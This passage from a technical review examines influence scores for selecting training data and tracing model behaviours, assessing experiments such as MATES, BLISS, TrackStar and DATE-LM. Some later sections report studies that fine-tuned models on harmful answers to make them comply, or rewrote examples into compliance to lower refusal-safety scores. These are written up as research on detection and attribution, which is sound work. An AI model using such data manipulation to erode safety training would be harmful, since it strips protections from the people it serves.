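| ARC-Easy, choosing a letter | 42.4 | 58.0 | 45.5 |
| ARC-Easy, answering in words | 43.0 | 58.5 | 45.8 |
| FLAN | 45.1 | 56.2 | 46.0 |

The averages differ by at most half a point, with standard errors of 1.4. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that their scores are robust across validation sets, which seems fair for the average. But using FLAN instead of LAMBADA raised accuracy on the science questions by 2.9 points and lowered it on BoolQ by the same amount. Both changes are larger than any difference in the averages, though neither is certain, because each result has a standard error of about one point and there was only one short run per validation set.

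The ARC-Easy column also shows a risk in choosing validation texts only because they resemble the target task. Scores based on ARC-Easy's own training questions improved its test accuracy by less than a point over scores based on LAMBADA, and FLAN did better than either format.

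## What happens when models train on high-scoring examples

A developer can test all five premises at once by training a model on high-scoring examples and checking whether it does better on benchmarks. If it does, the scores are useful even if no premise holds exactly. A failure is harder to interpret, because any premise could be wrong, or the developer may not have found the high-scoring examples. The last possibility matters a lot, since the large experiments mostly select data using scores that a small model predicts from each example's text.

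### Training on measured scores

To test measured scores directly, Xing and colleagues ranked the 20,000 code samples by their one-step scores at the final checkpoint for each of their seven tasks, then continued training the model on either the top 10,000 or the bottom 10,000. They ran five experiments, each repeated five times, covering every step from scoring to evaluation. The models trained on the top half did better on most tasks.

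The scores therefore contain some information about benchmark results. It is less clear whether selecting the top half beats selecting at random, because the comparison apparently had no group trained on random samples. If scores are normally distributed, the top half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean and the bottom half 0.8 below it, so the gap between them is twice the gap between the top half and a random half. The harm could also be concentrated in a few very bad files. If accuracy were 20.3% for the top half, 20.2% for a random half and 19.0% for the bottom half, comparing only the top and bottom halves would make selection look successful, even though it improved on random sampling by only 0.1 percentage points.

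The test was probably also very short. Xing and colleagues say they kept the training settings of earlier work, and MATES used batches of 512 sequences. At that size, one pass over 10,000 samples takes about 20 steps, which is too few to show whether the benefit lasts. The validation problems also came from the benchmarks. Xing and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the scores and actual results.

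For web text, Yu and colleagues compared measured and predicted scores in a final stage of 200 steps, starting from their 410-million-parameter model at step 40,000. Average accuracy on nine tasks was 45.6% with measured scores, 45.4% with predicted scores, and 44.8% with DsDm, an older influence method that scores all the text in advance using a fixed model. This comparison has no random group either. The first two results may be close because the predictions are nearly as useful as the measured scores, or because 200 steps are too few to reveal a difference.

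### How MATES selects a corpus

MATES alternates between training the model and predicting scores:

1. Train the language model on random text for 10,000 steps.
2. Measure one-step scores for a sample of other texts, 80,000 the first time and 20,000 in each later round.
3. Fine-tune BERT-base, a small text-reading model, to predict these scores. In later rounds, continue from the previous version of the predictor.
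4. Predict a score for every text in the pool and sample 20% of them, favoring those with high predictions.
5. Train the language model on the sample for 10,000 steps, then go back to step 2.

Yu and colleagues ran this for 50,000 steps, or 25 billion tokens, on C4. They compared it with several other methods. QuRating uses ratings of educational value that originally came from GPT-3.5, and SemDeDup removes texts that are close in meaning. The table gives average accuracy on nine tasks, with compute in units of 10¹⁹ operations, including both training and selection:

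| Method | Accuracy, 410 million parameters, % | Accuracy, 1 billion parameters, % | Compute, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5 | 46.4 | 6.4 |
| LESS | 44.6 | not run | 246.4 |
| DsDm | 44.9 | 46.7 | 10.7 |
| QuRating | 45.2 | 46.9 | 26.4 |
| SemDeDup | 45.2 | 47.1 | 7.8 |
| MATES | 45.8 | 47.5 | 8.1 |

In these 2024 results, LESS used about thirty times as much compute as MATES and barely beat random selection. SemDeDup, which uses no influence scores, achieved more than half the gain of MATES at both sizes.

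The gains of 1.3 and 1.1 points are about 2.0 and 1.7 standard errors, if errors on the nine tasks are independent. The standard error on a typical single task is roughly 1.4 points, so that of a nine-task average is about 1.4/√9, or 0.5, and that of the difference between two models is about 0.65. Yu and colleagues report about 1.4 for the averages too, which would make the gains look like noise, but averaging over nine tasks should reduce the error. The larger model also scored higher with MATES than with random data on all nine tasks, which would be unlikely if selection had no effect.

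These standard errors only cover variation from the choice of test questions. Each method had only one training run, and results also vary by chance between runs. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) measured this variation in a different selection experiment. For models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on randomly selected text, average accuracy had a standard deviation between training seeds of 0.56 points on one corpus and 0.41 on another. If the standard deviation is 0.56 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so a gain of 1.1 points from one pair of runs is encouraging but not conclusive.

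Two later results support MATES. Hao and colleagues retested the smaller model's published checkpoint and got an average of 45.7%, although two tasks came out 0.9 points lower than before. MATES also beat random selection at both sizes in the Group-MATES experiments by Yu and colleagues, but the same person led both projects, so this second result isn't an independent replication.

The savings in compute look more impressive than the gains in accuracy. At 1 billion parameters, MATES reached the accuracy of random selection with 43% of the total compute. The saving is large partly because accuracy improves slowly late in a run, so gaining one more point takes a lot of extra training. Selection also takes up a larger share of the time than of the operations, because scoring one example at a time uses the hardware inefficiently. It accounted for 22% of the total operations for the smaller model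 and 12% for the larger one, but Hao and colleagues found that it took 18 and 30 hours, compared with two and four days for training on the same number of processors.

### The attempt on code

Xing and colleagues used the same procedure on their code model, with much worse results. They first trained it on 20 billion tokens of random code, scored about 20,000 samples, and trained RoBERTa-base, a language model similar to BERT, to predict the scores. They used its predictions to choose the next 20 billion tokens, and repeated the process until the code model had trained on 100 billion. The resulting model was not clearly better than one trained on random code, even though the validation problems came from the benchmarks themselves.

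The predictions correlated poorly with measured scores. The Spearman correlation never exceeded 0.16 at any stage of training, and it was only 0.16 at the final checkpoint even with 80,000 labeled samples. Yu and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.7 at step 40,000 of the MATES run.

A correlation of 0.16 may be hardly better than what a file's programming language alone would give. In the four tasks with detailed figures, differences between languages account for 0.2% to 1.8% of the variation in scores. Predicting the average score for its language for each file would therefore give a correlation of between 0.05 and 0.13.

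Such a weak predictor would struggle to improve on random selection. How much it could help also depends on how the developer uses the predictions. MATES samples texts with weights proportional to e raised to the power of the predicted score, so a text whose prediction is one unit higher is 2.7 times as likely to come up in each draw. The unit is probably one standard deviation of the measured scores, because Yu and colleagues normalize the scores before training the predictor. The next table shows how far above the mean the selected texts' measured scores would be on average, in standard deviations. It assumes normally distributed scores and a predictor that makes cautious guesses when it has little information, as a well-fitted regression does:

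| Correlation of predicted with measured scores | Taking the top 20% | Sampling 20% as in MATES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.78 |

Xing and colleagues say they used the same settings as earlier work. If that includes the sampling rule, their selected code scored only about 0.02 standard deviations better than random code, and no benchmark could have detected the difference. Their result is strong evidence against this predictor for code, but almost no evidence on whether truly high-scoring code would help.

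When Yu and colleagues had MATES take the top 20% of examples outright for the last 10,000 steps, average accuracy was 45.2%, compared with 45.8% for sampling. By this calculation, taking the top 20% should also more than double the advantage in average score, so the higher scores didn't bring higher accuracy. They attribute the drop to lower diversity, which would fit the evidence that the best individual examples tend to duplicate one another. However, one run per setting isn't enough to establish this, and more than half of the drop came from BoolQ.

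### Why prediction worked for web text and not for code

Noise in the measured scores can't be the main reason for the poor predictions. Scores at 80 and 100 billion tokens have a correlation of 0.69, so a perfect predictor of what the two sets share could reach a correlation of about √0.69, or 0.83, with either one. Something about each sample therefore keeps its score fairly stable over 20 billion tokens of training, but RoBERTa could not detect it in the text. The score may depend heavily on how well the code model already predicts the sample, because this affects the size of the gradient, and RoBERTa has no access to that information.

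The choice of validation task may explain part of the difference. MATES used LAMBADA, the last-word test, and a text-reading model may be able to predict many of the resulting scores by recognizing the kind of text, such as a story or an advertisement. Xing and colleagues used programming problems, for which the kind of file matters less. In the language calculation, nearly all the variation in scores is between files in the same language.

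BERT and RoBERTa were also pretrained mainly on English prose, which puts them at a disadvantage with assembly code. A similar explanation in the code study is that influence on code depends on many factors that a small model cannot capture. Repeating the test with a predictor pretrained on code would show whether the problem is the predictor's pretraining or the scores.

Averaging over tasks could make prediction harder still. Xing and colleagues seem to have predicted one score combined over all seven tasks, some of which favor opposite kinds of file. If two tasks have equally spread scores with a correlation of −0.38, as DS-1000 and one HumanEval variant do, their average is about 56% as spread out as either one. Yu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be more accurate for validation tasks whose scores were more spread out. Predicting each task's score separately and then combining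 the predictions might therefore work better, but it wouldn't resolve the conflict between the tasks.

Outliers are a less likely explanation. Both studies trained their predictors by minimizing squared error, which a few extreme scores can dominate. But Xing and colleagues describe their averaged scores as roughly normal, so there were probably too few extreme values to explain a correlation of 0.16.

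### Perplexity and ratings from GPT-4o

Xing and colleagues conclude that the high-scoring files could not be identified using perplexity or GPT-4o's educational ratings. Average influence scores mostly differed by no more than 0.0004 between perplexity ranges and 0.0001 between ratings, so knowing a file's perplexity or rating barely narrows down its influence score. GPT-4o also rated as many as 90% of the files 1 or 2 out of 5, so its ratings did little to distinguish most of them.

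Xing and colleagues take this disagreement as a sign that these filters may not suit code, because the filters fail to identify a sample's "true contribution". That assumes the influence score measures the contribution correctly. But there is some independent evidence that the filters' ratings work, so the disagreement also counts against the score. Xing and colleagues themselves note that the Phi models learned from code filtered by educational value, which helped to find well-structured, well-annotated examples.

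The two measures could also disagree without either being wrong. A clear tutorial on sorting a list might score near zero after 100 billion tokens of training because the model can already sort lists, but it could have been very useful at the start. A strange file could score highly because it resembles one validation problem. The study did not run the obvious test, which would be to compare three models, one trained on top-rated code, one on high-scoring code and one on random code.

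No method is clearly best on web text. On C4, QuRating beat random selection at both model sizes but did worse than MATES. On DCLM, the classifier for educational value beat random selection only for the smaller model. Ratings and one-step scores probably each find some useful text that the other misses.

### Learning scores from a small model's training

BLISS tries to avoid both the one-step horizon and the scoring of individual examples on the large model. Hao and colleagues, who presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, use two small models instead. A score model gives each text a number h, and a proxy model, which stands in for the large model, trains on the texts with weights

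weight of a text = e^h / (sum of e^h over all the texts)

In practice, the sum covers only the current batch. After the proxy trains, its validation loss measures how well the weights worked, and the program adjusts the score model to lower that loss. The proxy is also trained to match the large model's predictions, so that the two respond to data in similar ways. Once training is finished, the score model rates the whole pool and the large model trains on the top 20%.

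The update rule is closer to ordinary influence scores than this description suggests. It raises a text's score if

g(x) · z > weighted average of g · z over the batch

where g(x) is the proxy's gradient on the text and z is an estimate of the inverse Hessian times the validation gradient. This is the classical influence formula, applied to the proxy and measured relative to the batch. Hao and colleagues estimate z with only three steps of an iterative solver, with a step size of 0.01. If the solver starts at zero, z comes out close to 0.03 times the validation gradient except in directions of very high curvature, so the score model mostly learns from a gradient dot product.

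The longer horizon comes from training the proxy for several steps between updates to the score model. The proxy took five steps between updates when the target model had 1 billion parameters, but only one when the target had 410 million, so the smaller experiment doesn't really test looking several steps ahead.

With the smaller model, average accuracy was 45.9% for BLISS and 45.7% for the retested MATES checkpoint. With the larger model, the averages were 47.9% and 47.5%. Both differences are smaller than their standard error of about 0.65 points, so the two methods performed about equally well. Selection with BLISS took about 5 hours for the smaller model and 12 for the larger one, compared with 18 and 30 for MATES, but BLISS used more memory.

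The gap was bigger when Hao and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the texts selected in the 1-billion-parameter experiment. After three rounds, or 15 billion tokens, BLISS had an accuracy of 49.0% and MATES 47.6%. But both used random text in the first round, and MATES finished that round 0.7 points ahead, so chance differences between runs can be half as large as the final gap. No model continued on random text after the first round, so it's unclear how much of the later improvement came from selection rather than more training.

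Results from tests of the method's components also depended heavily on one benchmark, BoolQ. Replacing the two-level optimization with a simpler version lowered the average by about half a point, but BoolQ accounted for three quarters of the drop. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that BoolQ has a large effect on their averages. For comparisons this close, it would help to leave out BoolQ or report results with and without it.

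### Simple methods as controls

A developer can get part of the benefit of influence scores by choosing text that resembles the target task. Fan and Jaggi (2026) compared the two approaches in *DAiSy* while testing their own method, which needs less compute. Training already involves computing a gradient for every text, and comparing each gradient with the validation gradient takes little extra work. DAiSy uses these comparisons to fit a linear formula that predicts a new text's score from its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Scoring new text requires no pass through the language model, and the whole method adds about 5.6% to training compute.

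The tests of DAiSy used models with 124 million and 720 million parameters, trained on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. The validation set was made up of questions from the training portions of five reasoning benchmarks. DAiSy did better than random selection, MATES and the other methods tested. MATES may have been at a disadvantage because its predictor was out of date for longer, with updates every 32,000 steps compared with every ten for DAiSy's formula.

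The similarity method in this experiment ranked texts by how close their embeddings were to the average embedding of the target questions. It worked about as well as DAiSy when each batch was selected from a pool two or four times its size. DAiSy did better only with much larger pools, where similarity stopped improving. MATES keeps one text in five, and at that level of selection, much of the effect of a targeted influence score could come from topic matching. This is a good reason to include a similarity baseline as well as a random one.

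Random selection can be hard to beat. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested a filter for fine-tuning data that scored reasoning examples by how well structured they were, rather than by influence. The prediction, made in advance, was that the best 15,607 examples would beat a random set of the same size by more than 2 points. The selected set reached 69.5% and the random one 69.0%, a difference well within noise. Training on all 62,562 examples also gave 69.5%. An earlier comparison had seemed to favor smaller, selected sets, but the sets it compared came from different versions of the data. That mistake is easy to make when testing any selection method, including influence scores.

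Fan and Jaggi cite a 2023 finding by Kaddour and colleagues that, for language models, the gains from selecting data during training largely vanish once the compute used for selection is included in the total. A developer could instead use that compute to train on more randomly chosen data. MATES still showed a gain in its own experiments after including selection compute, at least when compute was measured in operations.

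### Do small models respond to data as large ones do?

A developer who scores data with a small model needs the same data to help a large one. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of several sizes on ten corpora and compared their losses on six test sets. Six corpora came from single sources such as Wikipedia or scientific papers, and selection methods produced the other four. For each test set, the table shows R², the share of the variation in the large model's loss that the small model's loss accounts for. The models had 57 million and 760 million parameters, and the small one trained with 175 times less compute:

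| Test set | R² |
|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag (completing a description) | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.97 |
| The Pile (mixed text) | 0.89 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.65 |

Small models were often informative even when their accuracy was no better than guessing. But the smallest, with 40 million parameters, predicted the large model's losses poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA.

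As in the DataDecide comparison, the corpora differ so much that agreement is easier than it would be for two files from the same website. The table's lowest agreement between small and large models is on SQuAD, which is concerning because all four selected corpora were aimed at SQuAD.

Khaddaj and colleagues' selection experiment comes closer to the question about single examples. They used DsDm to estimate the influence of individual texts, with scoring models of 125 million to 760 million parameters. They then trained 760-million-parameter models on the selected texts and tested them on LAMBADA and SQuAD. Selected data gave much better results than random data, whatever the size of the scoring model. The improvement shrank only when the scoring model had trained with less than about a quarter of the 760-million-parameter model's compute.

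This is some of the clearest evidence that training on high-scoring text beats random selection, though the conditions were favorable. The researchers selected data for the same task they tested, so the model didn't have to improve across nine tasks. Selecting data for one task may do little for other abilities, or even harm them, as the trade-off between science questions and BoolQ in the MATES experiments suggests. The largest scoring model was only about six times the size of the smallest, so the experiment can't show whether a model with 125 million parameters could be used to select data for one with 100 billion.

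Yu and colleagues leave open whether MATES would work for models trained on trillions of tokens. A larger run has more text to choose from, and fitting a predictor would take a smaller share of its compute. But training also continues for much longer after each choice, and repeating the run with random data to find out whether the selection helped may take too much compute.

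## Whether high-scoring examples are responsible for particular behaviours

Developers choosing data care about average performance, but the same scores can help to explain one strange answer. The validation set then shrinks to that answer, or to a few hundred outputs of the same kind, and the score estimates how much each training example made the output more or less probable. But calling an example "responsible" for the output can mean at least three things:

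- The example contains the relevant content, such as the fact that the model stated.
- The model would behave differently if it had trained without the example.
- The model would behave differently if someone had edited the example before training.

A page that gives the year a bridge opened may make no difference to the model's answer if other pages give it too, while a page that never mentions the bridge can make the model more likely to give the right year, for example by repeating that year many times.

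Editing can matter even when removal doesn't. To first order, replacing example x with a new version x′ lowers the validation loss by

(score of x′) − (score of x)

while deleting x lowers it by only −(score of x). If the original scores 0.0002 and the new version scores 0.0050, deletion raises the loss by 0.0002 and editing lowers it by 0.0048. The original's score is almost irrelevant to the second number.

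### Finding the relevant examples

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, made the best-known sceptical case, using the first meaning. They fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters on datasets in which they knew which examples ought to matter. One dataset mixed 20 answers to harmful requests with ordinary instructions, and the resulting models complied with about 90% of new harmful requests. For each test output, they checked whether the top-ranked training example belonged to the right category. They compared three influence methods (a gradient dot product, LiSSA and DataInf) with representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations on two texts. The table gives the percentage of correct top-ranked examples:

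| Right category | Influence methods, Llama 2 | Representation similarity, Llama 2 | Influence methods, Mistral | Representation similarity, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 50% of data | 92.5–95.0 | 97.5 | 82.5–92.5 | 100 |
| Harmful answers, 8% of data | 0.1–7.3 | 97.7 | 10.0–21.2 | 96.0 |
| Same emotion, of five | 26.7–33.2 | 88.5 | 35.5–43.8 | 92.2 |
| Same sentence transformation, of ten | 14.0–39.0 | 100 | 32.0–54.1 | 100 |
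| Same kind of arithmetic, of ten | 98.0–99.0 | 100 | 94.0–96.0 | 100 |

In the second row, all three influence methods did worse on Llama 2 than random guessing, which would be right 8% of the time. Noise alone wouldn't push accuracy down to 0.1%. This may be because these formulas don't divide by the length of the gradient, so a few ordinary examples with large gradients could rank first for every test output. Representation similarity looks better here than it does further down its ranking. On Mistral, its top-ranked example was nearly always harmful, but only 16% of its top 20 were.

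Li and colleagues offer three explanations: errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether training has converged, and a more basic mismatch between parameters and behavior. Fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers by 91 percentage points, while fine-tuning on harmless ones changed it by 0.2 points, but both moved the parameters the same distance, 0.13. They conclude that a change in parameters need not reflect a change in behavior.

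That is true of distance, but influence scores also depend on direction. In the earlier two-parameter model, starting from (1, 1), moving *a* by 0.2 toward zero lowers the loss by 0.18, while moving *b* by the same amount lowers it by 0.72. A dot product with the validation gradient captures most of this difference. The experiment is therefore a good argument against measuring influence by how far the parameters move, but a weaker one against influence functions.

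Another problem is that most of these tests counted category matches instead of measuring the effects of removing examples. An influence method that ranked an ordinary instruction first might have been right about what changed the model. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on the examples that each method selected. Examples chosen by representation similarity produced better models for emotions and sentence transformations, while all the methods did about equally well for arithmetic. The use of category matches therefore doesn't explain away the poor results of the influence methods they tested, although training on selected examples is a different test from removing them.

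Later results suggest that representation similarity depends partly on style. The benchmark *DATE-LM* hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones and measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. With Llama 3.1-8B, representation similarity scored 0.989. When the ordinary data also included safe refusals of harmful requests, its score fell to 0.585, and the score of the gradient method LESS fell from 0.627 to 0.372. WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognize harmful text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. A classifier is probably the better choice for someone who only wants to find harmful text.

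### Stating a fact and making it more probable

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024) separates the first meaning from a measured effect on the model. Its method, TrackStar, compares compressed gradients after rescaling them with the optimizer's history, correcting for curvature and scaling them to unit length. The paper uses TrackStar to score all 365 million passages of C4, the training corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model, for about 5,400 factual questions.

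For each method, they first checked whether any of the top ten passages stated the fact. They then took one training step on each passage, starting from the finished model each time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. This second test is a one-step score with a single answer as the validation set, except that it uses probability instead of loss. BM25 is a standard text search that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and Gecko compares text embeddings.

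| Method | Questions with the fact in the top ten | Average change in answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Text search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar was much better at finding passages that make the answer more probable. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even those known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose.

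Influential passages that don't state the fact often support a good guess. When the model correctly gave "Addis Ababa" as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, TrackStar's top passage was about a professor with the same first name, so the model may have inferred his nationality from his name. Other passages were irrelevant or repeated the answer many times.

The dot product's poor result is surprising because it is the first-order estimate of what one step does, so it should do well on a one-step test. Chang and colleagues think that dividing by the gradients' length removes noise. Their optimizer, Adafactor, may also play a part, since it limits how far one very large gradient can move the model. A long passage with a huge gradient would then get a huge score without causing a correspondingly large step. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about using raw dot products to find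 the cause of a single answer.

As models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and trained on more text, the passages TrackStar ranked highest contained the fact more often. Chang and colleagues infer that more capable models rely more on passages that contain the fact. Even in the largest model, though, the most influential passages still differed considerably from those that contained the fact.

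Text search methods such as BM25 also benefit when questions and passages use the same words. *DATE-LM* removed that advantage by consistently replacing names in the training text, for example changing Microsoft to Google. For Llama 3.1-8B, BM25 then placed 31% of the relevant passages in its top 50, compared with 63% for both gradient cosine similarity and representation similarity.

### Retraining without the evidence

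In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining to establish which text mattered before they checked the influence scores. They trained GPT-2-type models on a full training set and on a copy without any of the sentences that their filters identified as having some property, such as a reflexive pronoun or a particular fact. They kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. In these cases, the removed sentences as a group presumably made the difference, so a good influence method should rank those sentences highly.

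The results varied a lot by grammatical pattern. With the largest training set, 5.6 billion tokens, removed sentences made up as much as 86% of the best methods' top ten results for phrases like "there are few cars", but at most 51% for two other patterns and 30% for reflexive pronouns. Text search found reflexives perfectly because it only had to match words like "himself".

Many of the other 70% of top-ranked sentences were still relevant, so they weren't all mistakes. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", since both require a pronoun that matches the boy.

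For facts, at most 35% of the top ten were removed sentences that mention both things the fact connects. In the model trained on Wikipedia, the K-FAC method gave 66% of the top places to sentences that mention only one of the two, such as Paris without France. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these errors partly to dividing by gradient length, the correction that helped TrackStar so much, because it gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

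The factual test has a weaker basis than the grammatical one. The reported accuracies imply that the model trained on all of Wikipedia answered correctly on about 660 of the 3,221 facts tested. The model trained without the relevant sentences got 261 of those wrong, but it got about 158 others right. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers, since a model trained on less text about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of another country. But they trained only one pair of models, with the data in different orders, so some answers probably changed by chance. If most of the gains were due to chance, a similar number of the losses probably were too, and no influence method could find sentences responsible for those losses.

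Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, reversed the procedure by using the scores to decide what to remove. They studied 15 grammatical patterns in models with 67 million parameters, trained on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences:

1. Score every sentence by how much it supports the model's preference for grammatical sentences over nearly identical ungrammatical ones.
2. Use handwritten rules to set aside sentences that contain the pattern itself.
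3. Remove the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remain, about 2.5% of the corpus.
4. Retrain with the same starting parameters and data order, and test the model on new sentence pairs.
5. Compare the result with removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

The experiment included 270 models trained this way. Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for every pattern and all five sets of starting parameters. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing a pattern's own high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points relative to the original model, while removing another pattern's high-scoring sentences lowered it by only 0.3.

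This is strong evidence that the scores find text that affects a behavior, even when the text doesn't contain that behavior. One high-scoring sentence for a complicated reflexive construction was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive pronoun but lacks the relative clause in the test sentences. Sentences containing the tested pattern made up a median of only 5.7% of the top 60,000. For the five patterns that appeared in enough sentences to compare, removing 60,000 random sentences with the pattern did less damage than removing the high-scoring sentences without it.

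The size of the drop is harder to interpret. The new test pairs came from the same templates as the pairs used for scoring, and accuracy tended to fall most on patterns the models had barely learned. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that removing examples may mainly have changed preferences about the templates for those patterns. They also note that the scores approximate the proximal Bregman response, so the scores may not predict how large the effect of retraining will be.

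### Deleting an example or rewriting it

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on the third meaning in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They wanted to know which of 64,000 fine-tuning examples affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. For each of four models, they took the 1,600 examples with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest, then retrained the model after deleting a group, doubling its weight or replacing its answers. They used standard refusals as replacements in some runs and standard statements of compliance in others.

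Deletion and doubling had small, inconsistent effects and sometimes changed the behavior in the wrong direction. Trying other weights or other group sizes didn't produce a consistent pattern. Rewriting worked much better. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer after refusals replaced the original answers:

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
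|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

In all four models, replacing the answers in the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring examples with refusals worked better than doing the same to random examples, though for Gemma the lowest-scoring group had only a small lead. The sign of the score therefore mattered less than one might expect. Examples at both ends of the ranking tended to involve unanswerable questions, so rewriting them trained the model to refuse in the right situations. The scores were useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, but this doesn't show that those examples originally taught the model the behavior.

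A second test, on refusing harmful requests, shows how much of the effect comes from rewriting answers, regardless of which examples are chosen. The original OLMo2-7B scored 0.841 on HarmBench, where higher is safer. Doubling the weight of the highest-scoring examples should have made the model safer but lowered its score to 0.816, and doubling the weight of the lowest-scoring ones should have made it less safe but raised its score to 0.863. These differences are small enough to be noise. Replacing the answers in random examples with statements of compliance lowered the score to 0.631, and doing the same to the highest-scoring examples lowered it to 0.416. On WildJailbreak, another set of harmful requests, rewriting random examples reduced safety almost as much as rewriting the highest-scoring ones.

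Luo and colleagues argue that influential examples can be useful even when deleting them gives weak results, and the abstention results support this. A developer who wants to change a model can use the scores to help decide where to put new training data. But the scores do little to explain the original model's behavior, because the large effects came from answers that weren't in its training data.

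### Whether methods agree

When a developer traces an answer back to training examples, the choice of method can also largely determine which examples rank highest. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on five tasks and seven base models, ranking 1,000 random training documents each time. The methods relied on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from other models, or shared words. Rankings from different types of method had little in common, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. This held across model families and sizes.

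Even some gradient-based methods had near-zero rank correlations with each other, including plain gradient similarity and a version that corrects for curvature. Yet a simple regression on one method's scores could often predict which of two documents the other would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this to mean that the methods' scores are consistent about relative importance even though their full rankings differ.

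If two methods put 75% of random pairs in the same order, their Kendall correlation is 0.5, not zero. But Schoenegger and Roth fitted a separate regression for each test output, and each regression could reverse the order if that improved its predictions. Good predictions combined with an average correlation near zero may therefore mean, less reassuringly, that the methods agree for some outputs and give roughly opposite rankings for others. One method could then replace the other only if the developer already knew when to reverse it.

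When methods disagree, we can't tell from that alone which is wrong, and similar methods can agree because they make the same mistake. *DATE-LM* found that no method was best on all its tasks, although cosine similarity generally beat raw dot products for both harmful text and facts.

### From a group to a single example

Most of the retraining evidence is about groups, and removing a group can have a clear effect even if each score is nearly useless for predicting the effect of a single example. Suppose the scores of single sentences have a correlation of only 0.05 with their true effects, both are normally distributed, and effects add up. The top 2.5% of sentences would then have true effects averaging 0.12 standard deviations above the mean. For 60,000 sentences, as in the grammar experiment, the total would be about 7,000 standard deviations above the expected total for a random group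 of the same size, which would typically vary by only about 245. Removing the top group would therefore have a clear effect, but any one sentence in it would have only about a 55% chance of being more helpful than average.

The true correlation may be much higher than 0.05, but removing 60,000 sentences at once can't establish that. The extra drop of 12 points averages 0.0002 points per sentence, but it could be spread evenly or come nearly all from a few hundred sentences.

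We can infer somewhat more about single examples when removing a group has no clear effect. Luo and colleagues saw no reliable change after deleting 1,600 high-scoring examples, so deleting one would probably have had even less effect, unless the examples' effects cancelled out.

TrackStar's extra training step tests passages one at a time, although the published figures are averages over ten passages and thousands of questions. The step measures how training on a passage again would change the finished model. Chang and colleagues suspect that passages stating very common facts appeared less often among the top results partly because the model had learned those facts early in training.

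The most direct way to test one example is to replay the training run without it and check whether the strange answer becomes less likely. Earlier studies used this method to measure changes in loss over short runs, but none of the experiments in this section used it to test a behavior. If the answer remained just as likely, the developer would still have to rule out the possibility that near-copies of the example were producing it.
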